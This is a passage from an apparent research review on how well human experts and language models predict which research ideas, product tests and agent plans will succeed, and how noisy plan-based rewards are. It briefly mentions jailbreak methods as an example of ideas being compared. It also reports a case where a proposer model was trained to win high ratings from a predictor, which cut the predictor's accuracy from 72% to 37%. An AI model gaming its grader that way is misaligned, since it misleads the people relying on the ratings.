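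| 126 trials by American government "nudge units" | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |

In all three cases, predicting that nothing would have any effect would have given a smaller squared error than the experts' predictions did. The gym figure is so high that some practitioners may have misunderstood the question, since 2.5 extra visits would have nearly tripled attendance.

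However, overestimating every programme's effect by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. A forecaster who adds two visits to each true effect will have a large squared error but still pick the best programme. Such an overestimate also doesn't affect a plan-level reward that compares an agent's plans only with each other, as in the rubric training by Goel and colleagues. Overestimating does matter to someone deciding whether to run any of the plans.

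The gym forecasters' failure to rank the programmes therefore matters more here, though chance may partly explain it. The successful programmes differed by only about a quarter of a visit a week, and each programme had about 1,100 members on average, so part of the measured order must be luck. Even perfect forecasts of the true effects would not have matched that order exactly. In the key-pressing experiment, some conditions paid ten times as much as others, which made the differences larger and easier to predict.

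The gym study may be an unusually hard case. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual ones. Expertise in the relevant field again made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Giving extra weight to confident reviewers may therefore make funding decisions worse.

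*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans that researchers registered before economics studies and had the models predict the results. Their predictions were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect. The paper used only results released after the models' training data ended.

### Most product ideas fail

Technology companies test far more ideas than scientists can. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random half of its users and compares their behaviour with the other half's. Teams usually build a feature because they believe in it, so the share of tests that succeed indicates how often ideas approved by insiders work.

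Most ideas tested at several large technology companies did not work. Dmitriev (2016) reports that about a third of tested ideas at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse. Slides by Kohavi (2022) give success rates of 15% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) warns that companies may count successes differently and that such rates are only ballpark estimates.

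Teams with a low success rate may still choose better than chance. If only 2% of all the ideas employees suggested would have worked, a 10% success rate would be five times better than chance. Good ideas may also be harder to find in a product that engineers have been improving for years. Nobody can calculate the correlation between the teams' opinions and the results from these figures, because the companies report nothing about rejected ideas. The rates do show that approval by experienced insiders isn't enough reason to expect an idea to succeed.

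When most ideas fail, a test result can also mislead. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them work. A standard test detects about 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't work, about 2.5%, or 22, will look like improvements by chance. So roughly 22% of the apparent successes are false. The risk is much greater in small tests. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a website redesign that seemed to raise the conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the site wants, by 337%. The new design had 12 conversions among 75 visitors, and the old one had 3 among 82. They calculate a 63% chance that a result like this is false, even if a third of all such ideas work. An AI agent that runs many quick experiments and keeps the best result faces the same risk, and would need to repeat the winning experiment before trusting it.

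## Can AI models predict which idea will work?

AI models can pick the better of two machine-learning ideas more often than chance, and in one small test a specially trained model outscored human experts. But reported accuracy ranges from below 50% to 77%. Much of that range comes from how researchers chose the ideas, how they counted the answers and what they showed the model.

### Experts and a trained model on the same ideas

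In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods. For example, the ideas might be two ways to trick a language model into ignoring its safety training, compared by how often they succeed.

Wen and colleagues took the ideas and results from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, which had compared them on at least three benchmarks. The idea that did better on more benchmarks counted as better, and they dropped ties. A language model wrote a description of each idea without the results, and students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

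The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 6,000 pairs of ideas and added a tool that finds and summarises related papers. The system correctly predicted the better idea in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, and the tool could retrieve only older papers.

Twenty-five language-model researchers judged 45 of the more challenging pairs for comparison with the system. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Either figure typically varies by about seven percentage points by chance, so the system's lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

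The experts' other results give no sign of hidden skill. An individual expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. Using only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic raised the score to 60%, but with about nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-tossers would typically score nearly 70%.

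Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas from the execution study by Si and colleagues. In 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time. How much the result shows also depends on how often the new ideas won. If they lost in 60% of the pairs, always choosing the existing method would score 60%.

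### Answers that depend on the order

Language models comparing two ideas often favor one because of the order in which they appear. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that always picks the first idea scores 0%, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average.

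A score near 50% can therefore reflect some real ability. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's score of about 52% before fine-tuning as no better than random guessing. But a model that changes its answer with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders, which would earn half credit under ordinary scoring and earns none under this rule. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 20% of pairs, its ordinary accuracy was about 62%. The experts saw each pair only once, so the rule, if anything, understates the system's lead over them.

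Published pairs may also contain clues that have little to do with an idea's merits. Authors usually publish a new method because it beat the old ones, so a model might do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea's description didn't mislead it much either.

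They then had a language model suggest other possible biases, such as a preference for mathematically complex methods, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the suspected bias favoured the better idea and 69% when it favoured the worse one. The system may be slightly biased in these ways, but that can't explain most of its accuracy.

### When the pairs have a clear winner

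*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, which each rank methods by their results on one benchmark. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, chose it in 61.1%. Both figures use the same strict rule about order.

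All these pairs had a clear winner. Mule and colleagues measured the gap between two methods in standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores, and kept only pairs with gaps close to one, two or three. No gap was smaller than 0.8. The last row of the table shows a second test, on ideas from outside language research, which did not filter pairs by gap.

| Test pairs | Number | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
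|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of about 1 standard deviation | 494 | 71% | 62% |
| About 2 | 284 | 86% | 61% |
| About 3 | 91 | 85% | 56% |
| Other fields, any gap | 705 | 46% | 46% |

Mule leaves out pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.8 standard deviations, which are the hardest to judge. If leaderboard scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of randomly chosen pairs are that close. Under the same assumption, an evaluator that gets 77% of Mule's pairs right would get about 70% of random pairs right, and only about 58% of the close ones. A funder choosing among its finalists mostly has to compare close pairs.

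The filter alone would not explain the whole fall to 46% in the last row. The ideas in that row were also newer and came from unfamiliar fields, such as speech synthesis, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. In the main test, the ideas came from the same years as the training ideas and often from the same leaderboards. The model may have learned which kinds of method tend to top a particular leaderboard, which would help little elsewhere.

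Some of what these small models learned carries over to Wen's pairs. The model that did best on them got 67.5% right without having been trained on any of them. The fairer comparison is with Wen's fine-tuned system, which got 77%. Mule and colleagues instead compare the result with GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, which got about 51%.

Studies of complete machine-learning programs report accuracy below 77%. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 18,438 pairs of programs for *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, and language models picked the better one 61.5% of the time when they also had a checked report on the data. Foster and colleagues tested three models on an agent's own candidate programs, and the models reached 65% to 67%, even with near-ties excluded.

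### Predicting how much a change will help

Bansal and colleagues asked for a predicted score for each idea, because choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much either will help. They took eight tasks from old Kaggle competitions (public data analysis contests) and started each with a middling program. For each task, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to the program, then two follow-ups to each change. Each model implemented its own ideas. Of the 288 ideas, 269 had usable results.

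Five models then predicted the score each change would produce. To make tasks comparable, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common. The last column is calculated from R² and the column before it.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Predicted change per 1.0 of actual change | Actual change per 1.0 of predicted change |
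|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so someone using these forecasts to decide whether an experiment is worth running should lower the predicted gains. The fourth column would equal R² if a model's predictions were right on average, and it is higher for all five models. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea raised the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Any forecaster who is unsure will miss the full size of the most extreme results, so this gap is not a reason to raise the predictions.

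Accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so a few large changes can dominate its result.

One task, for example, was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that showed whether the data named the person who gave the pizza, which almost reveals whether the request succeeded. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, and Kimi K3 had predicted a fall of 0.54. This idea alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation on the task.

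The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, a model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same ideas. This is encouraging for agents that screen their own proposals, although favouritism may be more likely when a model grades a plan's quality than when it predicts a number.

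### Would sincere proposals be harder to judge?

Bansal and colleagues wanted both good and bad results, so they asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. These ideas still had to look plausible, with no sabotage or deliberate bugs. But 15% to 27% of them improved the score, depending on which model proposed them. Of the ideas meant to help, 88% of Fable 5.1's improved the score, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

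Including intentionally bad ideas probably makes prediction easier. By these figures, someone who knew only which request had produced each idea could have predicted the direction of the change up to 74% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which didn't have that information, was right 76% of the time. A proposer that is trying to suggest good ideas leaves out the ones it recognises as bad, so an evaluator with similar knowledge has fewer obvious failures to identify.

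Adding bad ideas widens the range of results, so it has the opposite effect to range restriction. Suppose the difference between the two requests accounts for a quarter of the variation in results, and Opus 5.5's predictions capture all of that quarter. Its R² among ideas with the same purpose would then be (0.49 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.32, and the correlation would fall from 0.70 to 0.57. The true share could be larger or smaller than a quarter. The dataset is public, so anyone can recalculate R² for the half of the ideas that were meant to work.

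The predictors also saw the exact code change, so they knew how the proposer would carry out the idea. A reviewer of a research proposal usually has only a description. When Bansal and colleagues withheld the change, R² fell for the three strongest models, though mostly by amounts within the margin of error. The models could still see the complete existing program and its score.

The study may understate the models' ability because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. Some of the variation in results is therefore luck that no evaluator could predict.

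*TasteVal* asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that people and AI models had proposed while trying to get the best result they could. The predictors saw descriptions of the experiments, along with earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, but no code. The paper also estimates how much luck affected the scores.

Predicting that the next experiment will repeat the run's last score gives an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeated runs of the same experiments varied enough that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Recent models' errors are about halfway between these two. Their predictions are useful for sincere proposals too, but this measure doesn't show how well the models would rank those proposals.

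### Knowing which results are predictable

Experiments in the natural sciences seem much harder to predict, for people as well as models. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts answered about 20% correctly in their own subfields.

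These percentages are not comparable with pairwise accuracy because only 40% of the questions were multiple choice. The rest required a written answer or a number within an accepted range. Guessing would score perhaps 10–13% overall, so both groups did better than chance. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, accuracy on the same experiments fell for almost every model.

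The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Both groups rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

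Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can matter more than average accuracy. A laboratory could skip some experiments whose results its experts consider obvious and spend the money on others. It couldn't safely use the models' own ratings to choose which experiments to skip. However, the models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible to predict, so experts could decide which of a model's predictions to trust.

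Language models may be poorly calibrated only in some fields. Zheng and colleagues report that when models compared machine-learning programs, their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. This may be because models know more about what makes those programs succeed than about what happens in a chemistry laboratory.

### What makes the predictions better

Training on past results produced some of the largest gains. It raised accuracy on Wen's pairs from about 52% to 77% for GPT-4.1, but only from 45% to 54% for the older GPT-3.5, so the model apparently needs enough knowledge to begin with. When Wen and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that had reached the right answer, it scored 48%. A model whose accuracy is near chance will often reach the right answer for bad reasons, and it learns little from training on them.

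A developer can also put past results in the prompt instead of training the model. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the records of earlier experiments and asked it to predict new ones in the same research setting. Across five settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62).

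Part of this gain may arise because new experiments resemble old ones. In four of the five settings, a simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments ranked new ones better than Opus 5 did without records. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model on past runs of machine-learning programs, found that a task's average results predict many of the scores.

Simple lookup fails when the setting changes. In one of Wang's examples, the idea was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. Similar ideas had mostly helped in other settings, so the lookup method predicted an improvement of 0.018. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without seeing any records, had predicted that the result would worsen by 0.035. Records from other settings still helped Opus 5 overall, raising its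 average correlation across five settings from 0.63 to 0.73.

Records can also go out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026), the pairwise accuracy of a predictor with fixed records fell from 72% to 37% as another model was trained to propose ideas the predictor would rate highly.

More detail improves predictions if it is relevant and correct. On 600 of Wen's pairs, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 42% to 53% with summaries of complete related papers, but fell to 39% with only the abstracts. Abstracts rarely include the comparisons that show which part of a method improved the results. In the natural-science questions, background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually made their answers worse.

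For a proposer, the useful details are probably those that define the experiment, such as the exact settings and the code. In Bansal's study, giving models both the code change and a description of the data clearly improved Opus 5.5's predictions but made little difference to those of the two weakest models.

Longer reasoning also helped mainly the strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but barely changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In one of Wang's settings, past results helped Opus 5 much more than longer reasoning did. The highest reasoning effort raised its rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but with past results in the prompt it reached 0.89 at the lowest effort.

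## Do AI agents with better-rated plans complete more tasks?

Better-rated plans seem to help AI agents very little. When a judge model rated agents' plans for simulated household tasks, its ratings barely correlated with whether the agents completed the tasks. But the ratings were too coarse to rule out a weak relation, and in another experiment poor plans clearly made agents less successful.

### Rating plans for household tasks

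*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) tested agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home. A typical task is to find a mug, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent types commands such as "go to countertop 1" and reads what happens. It can take at most 24 actions. When it writes its plan, it usually has to guess where the mug is.

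A judge model, Gemma-4-26B, rated each plan from 0 to 3. Its instructions followed the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which Jia, Huang and colleagues developed in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) to find out why agents fail. The framework uses a separate judge model for each question, such as whether the plan was good and whether the agent followed it.

Jia's plan-quality judge receives the record of the whole run but is instructed not to mention the agent's actions, the tools' outputs or the final answer, because it is "judging the strategy, not the outcome." It checks whether the plan uses tools that exist, uses them correctly and avoids looking up facts the agent already has. As an exception, if the agent rewrites its plan midway, the judge reads the error that prompted the change and decides whether the new plan deals with it.

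This separation helps a developer tell a bad plan from a good plan that the agent carried out badly. But a judge that has read about a failure may find faults in the plan that it would otherwise have missed, whatever its instructions. Oota and colleagues avoided this risk by showing their judge only the goal, the available tools and the first plan.

Four of the five arrangements tested used different planning styles, each with its own program for carrying out the plan. The fifth, Plan+ReAct, put the plan in the prompt of an ordinary agent that chooses one action at a time. The table gives the average rating and the share of tasks completed.

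| Planning style | DeepSeek-V4: rating | Completed | Qwen3.6: rating | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined: a fixed list of steps | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential: the agent can revise the plan after each step | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical: goals divided into smaller goals | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search: several rival plans, each carried out | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
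| Plan+ReAct | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

Oota and colleagues also compared plan ratings with success on individual tasks, in two runs of each combination of model and style. The 20 correlations range from −0.06 to 0.18 and average 0.03. With 134 tasks, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.09 in either direction, so one value as high as 0.18 among 20 is not surprising.

### Search had more attempts

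The ratings look even less useful for predicting task completion when comparing styles of plan. DeepSeek-V4 completed 91% of the tasks with its Search plans, which had the lowest average rating (2.53), and 64% with its Sequential plans, which averaged 2.84.

But this comparison isn't a fair test of the ratings, because Search carried out about 3.3 plans per task, starting afresh each time, while the other styles had one attempt. A judge model then picked the Search run that looked most successful, without access to the actual results. Extra attempts can make a large difference. When DeepSeek-V4 tried each task three times with Hierarchical planning, it succeeded at least once on 96% of them.

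Extra attempts don't explain all of Search's success. DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of the tasks when it acted without a plan. When it made three such attempts and the same kind of judge chose between them, it completed only 53%. Search may do better because its plans differ on purpose. One plan might be to look for a tomato in the fridge, and another to look on the countertop. A careful judge could mark down each plan for guessing, but together the plans cover the likely places.

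The task-by-task correlations largely avoid this problem because each compares tasks that the agent attempted in the same style, so they are better evidence that the ratings predicted little.

### Could the measurements hide a real relation?

The ratings were bunched near the top, which has the same effect as range restriction. If the judge gave DeepSeek-V4's Sequential plans only 2s and 3s, an average of 2.84 means that about 113 plans got a 3 and 21 got a 2. If those 21 plans succeeded 15 percentage points less often than the others, a rating of 2 would be a useful warning to anyone choosing plans, but the correlation would be only about 0.11, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 134 tasks.

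The results show some sign of this effect. The correlations average 0.11 in the three combinations of model and style with an average rating below 2.6, and zero in the other seven. But two of those three used Search, so the difference may be due more to the style than to the spread of ratings.

Success is also a yes-or-no outcome, so an agent that puts the mug in the coffee machine on its last permitted action counts the same as one that does it in six actions. Likewise, one that runs out of actions just before finishing counts the same as one that never finds the mug. Under a bell-curve model, recording only success or failure lowers the correlation with plan quality by about a fifth when 64% of tasks succeed, and by about two-fifths when 91% do. Using only two scores for plan quality, split 113 to 21, lowers it by a further third.

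The judge adds errors of its own. Gemma-4-26B, a mid-sized open model, completed only 15% of the household tasks when Oota and colleagues used it as a Plan+ReAct agent, far fewer than either model whose plans it rated. A model that does these tasks badly may also be bad at judging which plans will work. Even a stronger judge can be inconsistent. Jia and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the same runs five times, and plan quality had the lowest agreement of the six qualities they measured (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63). Random error at that level would lower a correlation by about another fifth. Rewriting the instructions with more detailed criteria raised the alpha to 0.81.

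Together, these three effects would shrink DeepSeek-V4's Sequential correlation to about 40% of its true size. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.2, and none of the 20 measured correlations was that high. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.08 and could easily be missed. So the study is good evidence against a strong relation between this judge's ratings and success, but not against a weak one.

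Another limitation is that each correlation compares plans for different tasks, some harder than others. For example, an expert needs about four steps to examine an object under a lamp and about nine to find two objects and put them away. Someone choosing between plans, or training on a plan-level reward, compares several plans for the same task, and the judge might be better or worse at that.

The judge was also told to assess whether the plan was a good strategy when the agent wrote it, so it wasn't predicting success. In Bansal's study, where the correlation reached 0.7, the models were asked to predict the result itself.

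### Agents leave their plans

A plan's rating can also fail to predict success because the agent doesn't follow the plan. To measure how often this happens, Oota and colleagues wrote a program that matches the steps of a plan to the agent's actions. The agent may take extra actions between steps, but a run counts as a departure if the agent skips a step or changes the order.

They applied this to Plan+ReAct agents in ALFWorld, on two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and on software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). According to the paper's abstract, agents kept to the plan in 22–45% of runs on three of these benchmarks. The detailed results vary more, from 12% for Gemma on software bugs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. The table gives the range across the three models.

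| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Some decline with length is inevitable because longer plans have more steps to miss. If every step carries the same risk, doubling a plan's length squares the chance of following all of it. On Mind2Web, agents followed an average of 32% of plans with four or five steps and about 10% of plans twice as long, as this calculation predicts. In ALFWorld, it predicts about 17% for the longer plans, but agents followed almost none of them. Something else must go wrong there, perhaps because an early wrong guess about where an object is makes the later steps useless.

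These percentages are rough. Two people independently judged whether the agent had kept to its plan in 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and they agreed on 71% of them. Their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.35. The program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, so the main difficulty may be deciding what counts as following a plan.

Departures from the plan probably aren't the main reason the ratings predicted success so poorly in ALFWorld. If they were, the ratings should predict success better in the Predefined style, where the program never changes the plan, but the four correlations there also average only 0.03. This test is imperfect because even in that style, the agents completed every step of the plan in only 54–59% of tasks.

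### Good plans, poor execution

An agent can also have a good plan but fail at the individual steps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated this problem from poor planning by giving agents plans based on experts' notes. The 104 tasks were on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. With the same plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17%.

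Most of the errors were basic. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in an agent that researches questions online. Of the 281 errors people had marked in its runs, only 14 concerned the quality of a plan, while 65 involved not following the plan and 128 involved using a tool incorrectly (some errors belonged to more than one group).

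When execution is this unreliable, even a perfect judge of plans would predict success poorly. Suppose half of an agent's plans are sound and succeed 36% of the time, while the flawed half succeed 20% of the time. A perfect judge's ratings would have a correlation of only 0.18 with success.

Aghzal's three models were all small ones from 2025. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes at each step, so the quality of its plan may matter more. Training can also make plans matter more. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Plans written by people helped the model achieve things it couldn't achieve alone, but only after reinforcement learning. Training it to imitate a larger model's plans and actions was not enough.

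Revising a plan partway through a task can also work better than following the original. Aghzal and colleagues let agents that got stuck revise their plans once, using what they had learned from the website. The agents completed more tasks with the revised plans, even though these were less similar to the experts' plans. A judge that scored plans by their similarity to an expert's would have given the originals higher scores.

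### When does the content of a plan matter?

Sometimes agents follow a plan closely but it makes little difference to the result. In *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026), three models handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop and an airline. Each task involved two useful pieces of information, such as the details of two orders, and the agent could look up either one first. The agent had a plan that started with the first piece, a plan that started with the second, or no plan.

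The agents nearly always followed the plan they were given. Switching plans changed the chance that an agent looked up a given item first by 82 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. But having a plan changed the success rate by only −7 to +5 points compared with having none, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. For one model on the airline tasks, switching plans always changed the first step, yet the success rate was 31% with no plan, 31% with one plan and 33% with the other. With either plan, the model also generated and processed about 50% more text.

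The experiment had 28 tasks and three attempts per condition, so it could have missed a useful gain or a harmful loss. In a further 12 tasks, involving travel, banking and office software, the changes ranged from −19 to +8 points. The results show that a plan can visibly control an agent's behaviour without making it more successful. They don't show that better plans are useless, because nobody rated the plans and Li and colleagues chose tasks in which either order was acceptable. If a judge preferred one of these plans to the other, the difference it scored probably mattered little.

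The experiment also shows that only removing an agent's plan can be a misleading way to test whether the agent uses it. In a larger set of shop tasks, one model started by looking up the first item 91% of the time when the plan said to and 85% of the time with no plan. That small difference might suggest that the model ignored the plan, but when the plan named the other item instead, the model almost never started with the first.

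Larger differences between plans do affect success. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix software problems with different plans or none. A standard plan helped the agent fix more problems, and reminding it of the plan during the run also helped. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Plan ratings may therefore be most useful for rejecting poor plans. Grant reviewers, similarly, agree most about the weakest proposals. The household tasks tested this use only weakly, because the judge rated most of the plans highly.

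## How noisy is a reward based on the plan alone?

A score for an untested plan usually contains more noise than information about how the plan will turn out. Noise here means everything in the score that is unrelated to the plan's results, including a grader's consistent preference for confident prose as well as carelessness and luck. For vague, open-ended proposals, the variance of the noise is probably at least 15 times the variance of the plans' real quality. For precise changes to a machine-learning program, the ratio is perhaps between two and ten.

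### Putting the studies on one scale

Studies of advance judgement report their results in different units. The most convenient common unit is the correlation r, the evaluator's predictive validity.

Pairwise accuracy converts to r if scores and results both follow bell curves. Take two plans at random. The evaluator ranks them correctly if the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their results. We can picture these two differences as positions along two lines drawn through the centre of a round cloud of points. The cosine of the angle between the lines is r, and the signs disagree for a share of the cloud equal to that angle divided by 180°. If r is 0.5, for example, the angle is 60° and the evaluator gets a third of the pairs wrong. In general:

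pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 therefore correspond to accuracies of about 53%, 60% and 75%. Inverting the formula gives r = sin(π(p − 1/2)) for an accuracy p. A rank correlation ρ converts to r = 2 sin(πρ/6), which is very close to ρ itself.

Yes-or-no outcomes weaken a correlation, so they need a further adjustment. If success means passing a threshold on a bell curve of results, the adjusted correlation is r√(p(1 − p))/h, where p is now the share of plans that succeed and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold. In the MIT mentoring study, 22.4% of the start-ups succeeded, which gives h = 0.30 and raises the correlation from 0.13 to 0.18. The Canadian analysts' pairwise accuracy of 81% also changes, to about 70% on the common scale, because it came from comparing inventions that reached the market with inventions that did not,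 which is easier than comparing two inventions at random.

| Evaluator and plans | r | Pairwise accuracy | Why the figure may be too low | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH panels, grants in the top fifth of scores (Fang and colleagues) | 0.09 | 53% | Narrow range of scores | Scores and citations both improved over time |
| Panels in another biomedical programme (Gallo and colleagues) | About 0.2 | 56% | Only funded grants | Scores and citations both improved over time |
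| Judges of Nigerian business plans (McKenzie and Sansone) | About 0 | 50% | Only the better half of the plans | No clear reason |
| About 144 MIT mentors together, start-up summaries (Scott and colleagues) | 0.18 | 56% | Mentors could only volunteer or not | Many opinions pooled; part of the effect reflects industry and patents |
| Canadian analysts, inventions, 1989–1993 and then 1994–2001 (Åstebro and Koehler) | 0.6, then 0.2 | 70%, then 56% | Only five grades, and most ideas got a D | Some inventors may have given up after a bad grade |
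| Researchers, untested ideas about prompting (Si and colleagues) | 0.02 | 51% | Few reviews before and after | Reviewers may share tastes at both stages |
| Academics, incentives for a dull task (DellaVigna and Pope) | 0.42 alone, 0.84 averaged | 64%, 82% | No clear reason | Large differences in pay; forecasters saw three results |
| Five AI researchers voting, 45 pairs of published ideas (Wen and colleagues) | −0.03 | 49% | Hard pairs | Ties removed |
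| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the same 45 pairs | 0.44 | 64% | Hard pairs; answers that changed with the order counted as wrong | Ties removed |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, all 1,585 pairs | 0.75 | 77% | Same rule about order | Ties removed |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 0.41 | 64% | Same rule about order | New ideas may usually lose |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, leaderboard methods (Mule and colleagues) | 0.75 | 77% | Same rule about order | No close pairs; familiar leaderboards |
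| Language models, complete programs (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.35 | 62% | No clear reason | Models also saw a checked report on the data |
| Three judge models, an agent's candidate programs (Foster and colleagues) | 0.45–0.51 | 65–67% | Candidates from one agent may be alike | Near-ties removed |
| Five models, changes to programs (Bansal and colleagues) | 0.36–0.70 | 62–75% | Each idea run only once | Half the ideas were meant to do harm |
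| Claude Opus 5, experiments without and then with past results (Wang and colleagues) | 0.53, then 0.79 | 68%, then 79% | No clear reason | New experiments resemble old ones |
| Gemma-4-26B, plans for household tasks (Oota and colleagues) | 0.04 | 51% | Most plans got top marks; weak judge model | No clear reason |

The real differences between settings are probably smaller than the table suggests. Several of the highest entries come from studies that removed close pairs or added deliberately bad ideas, which makes judging easier. Several of the lowest come from studies with a narrow range of plans or noisy results.

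The table also doesn't show that AI models judge plans better than people do. Most of the human evaluators judged projects that lasted years and were measured by results such as citations or revenue, while most of the AI models judged a described method or a change to a program, measured by a benchmark score. When academics forecast something equally specific, how fast people would press two keys, even a single forecaster reached 0.42. Only Wen and colleagues asked people and a model the same question, using 45 pairs, and the model's lead could be luck.

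### How much noise a correlation implies

Suppose a score is the plan's true value plus noise that has nothing to do with that value. The two variances then add up to the variance of the scores, and r² is the share that comes from the true value (the signal). Rearranging gives:

noise variance ÷ signal variance = 1/r² − 1

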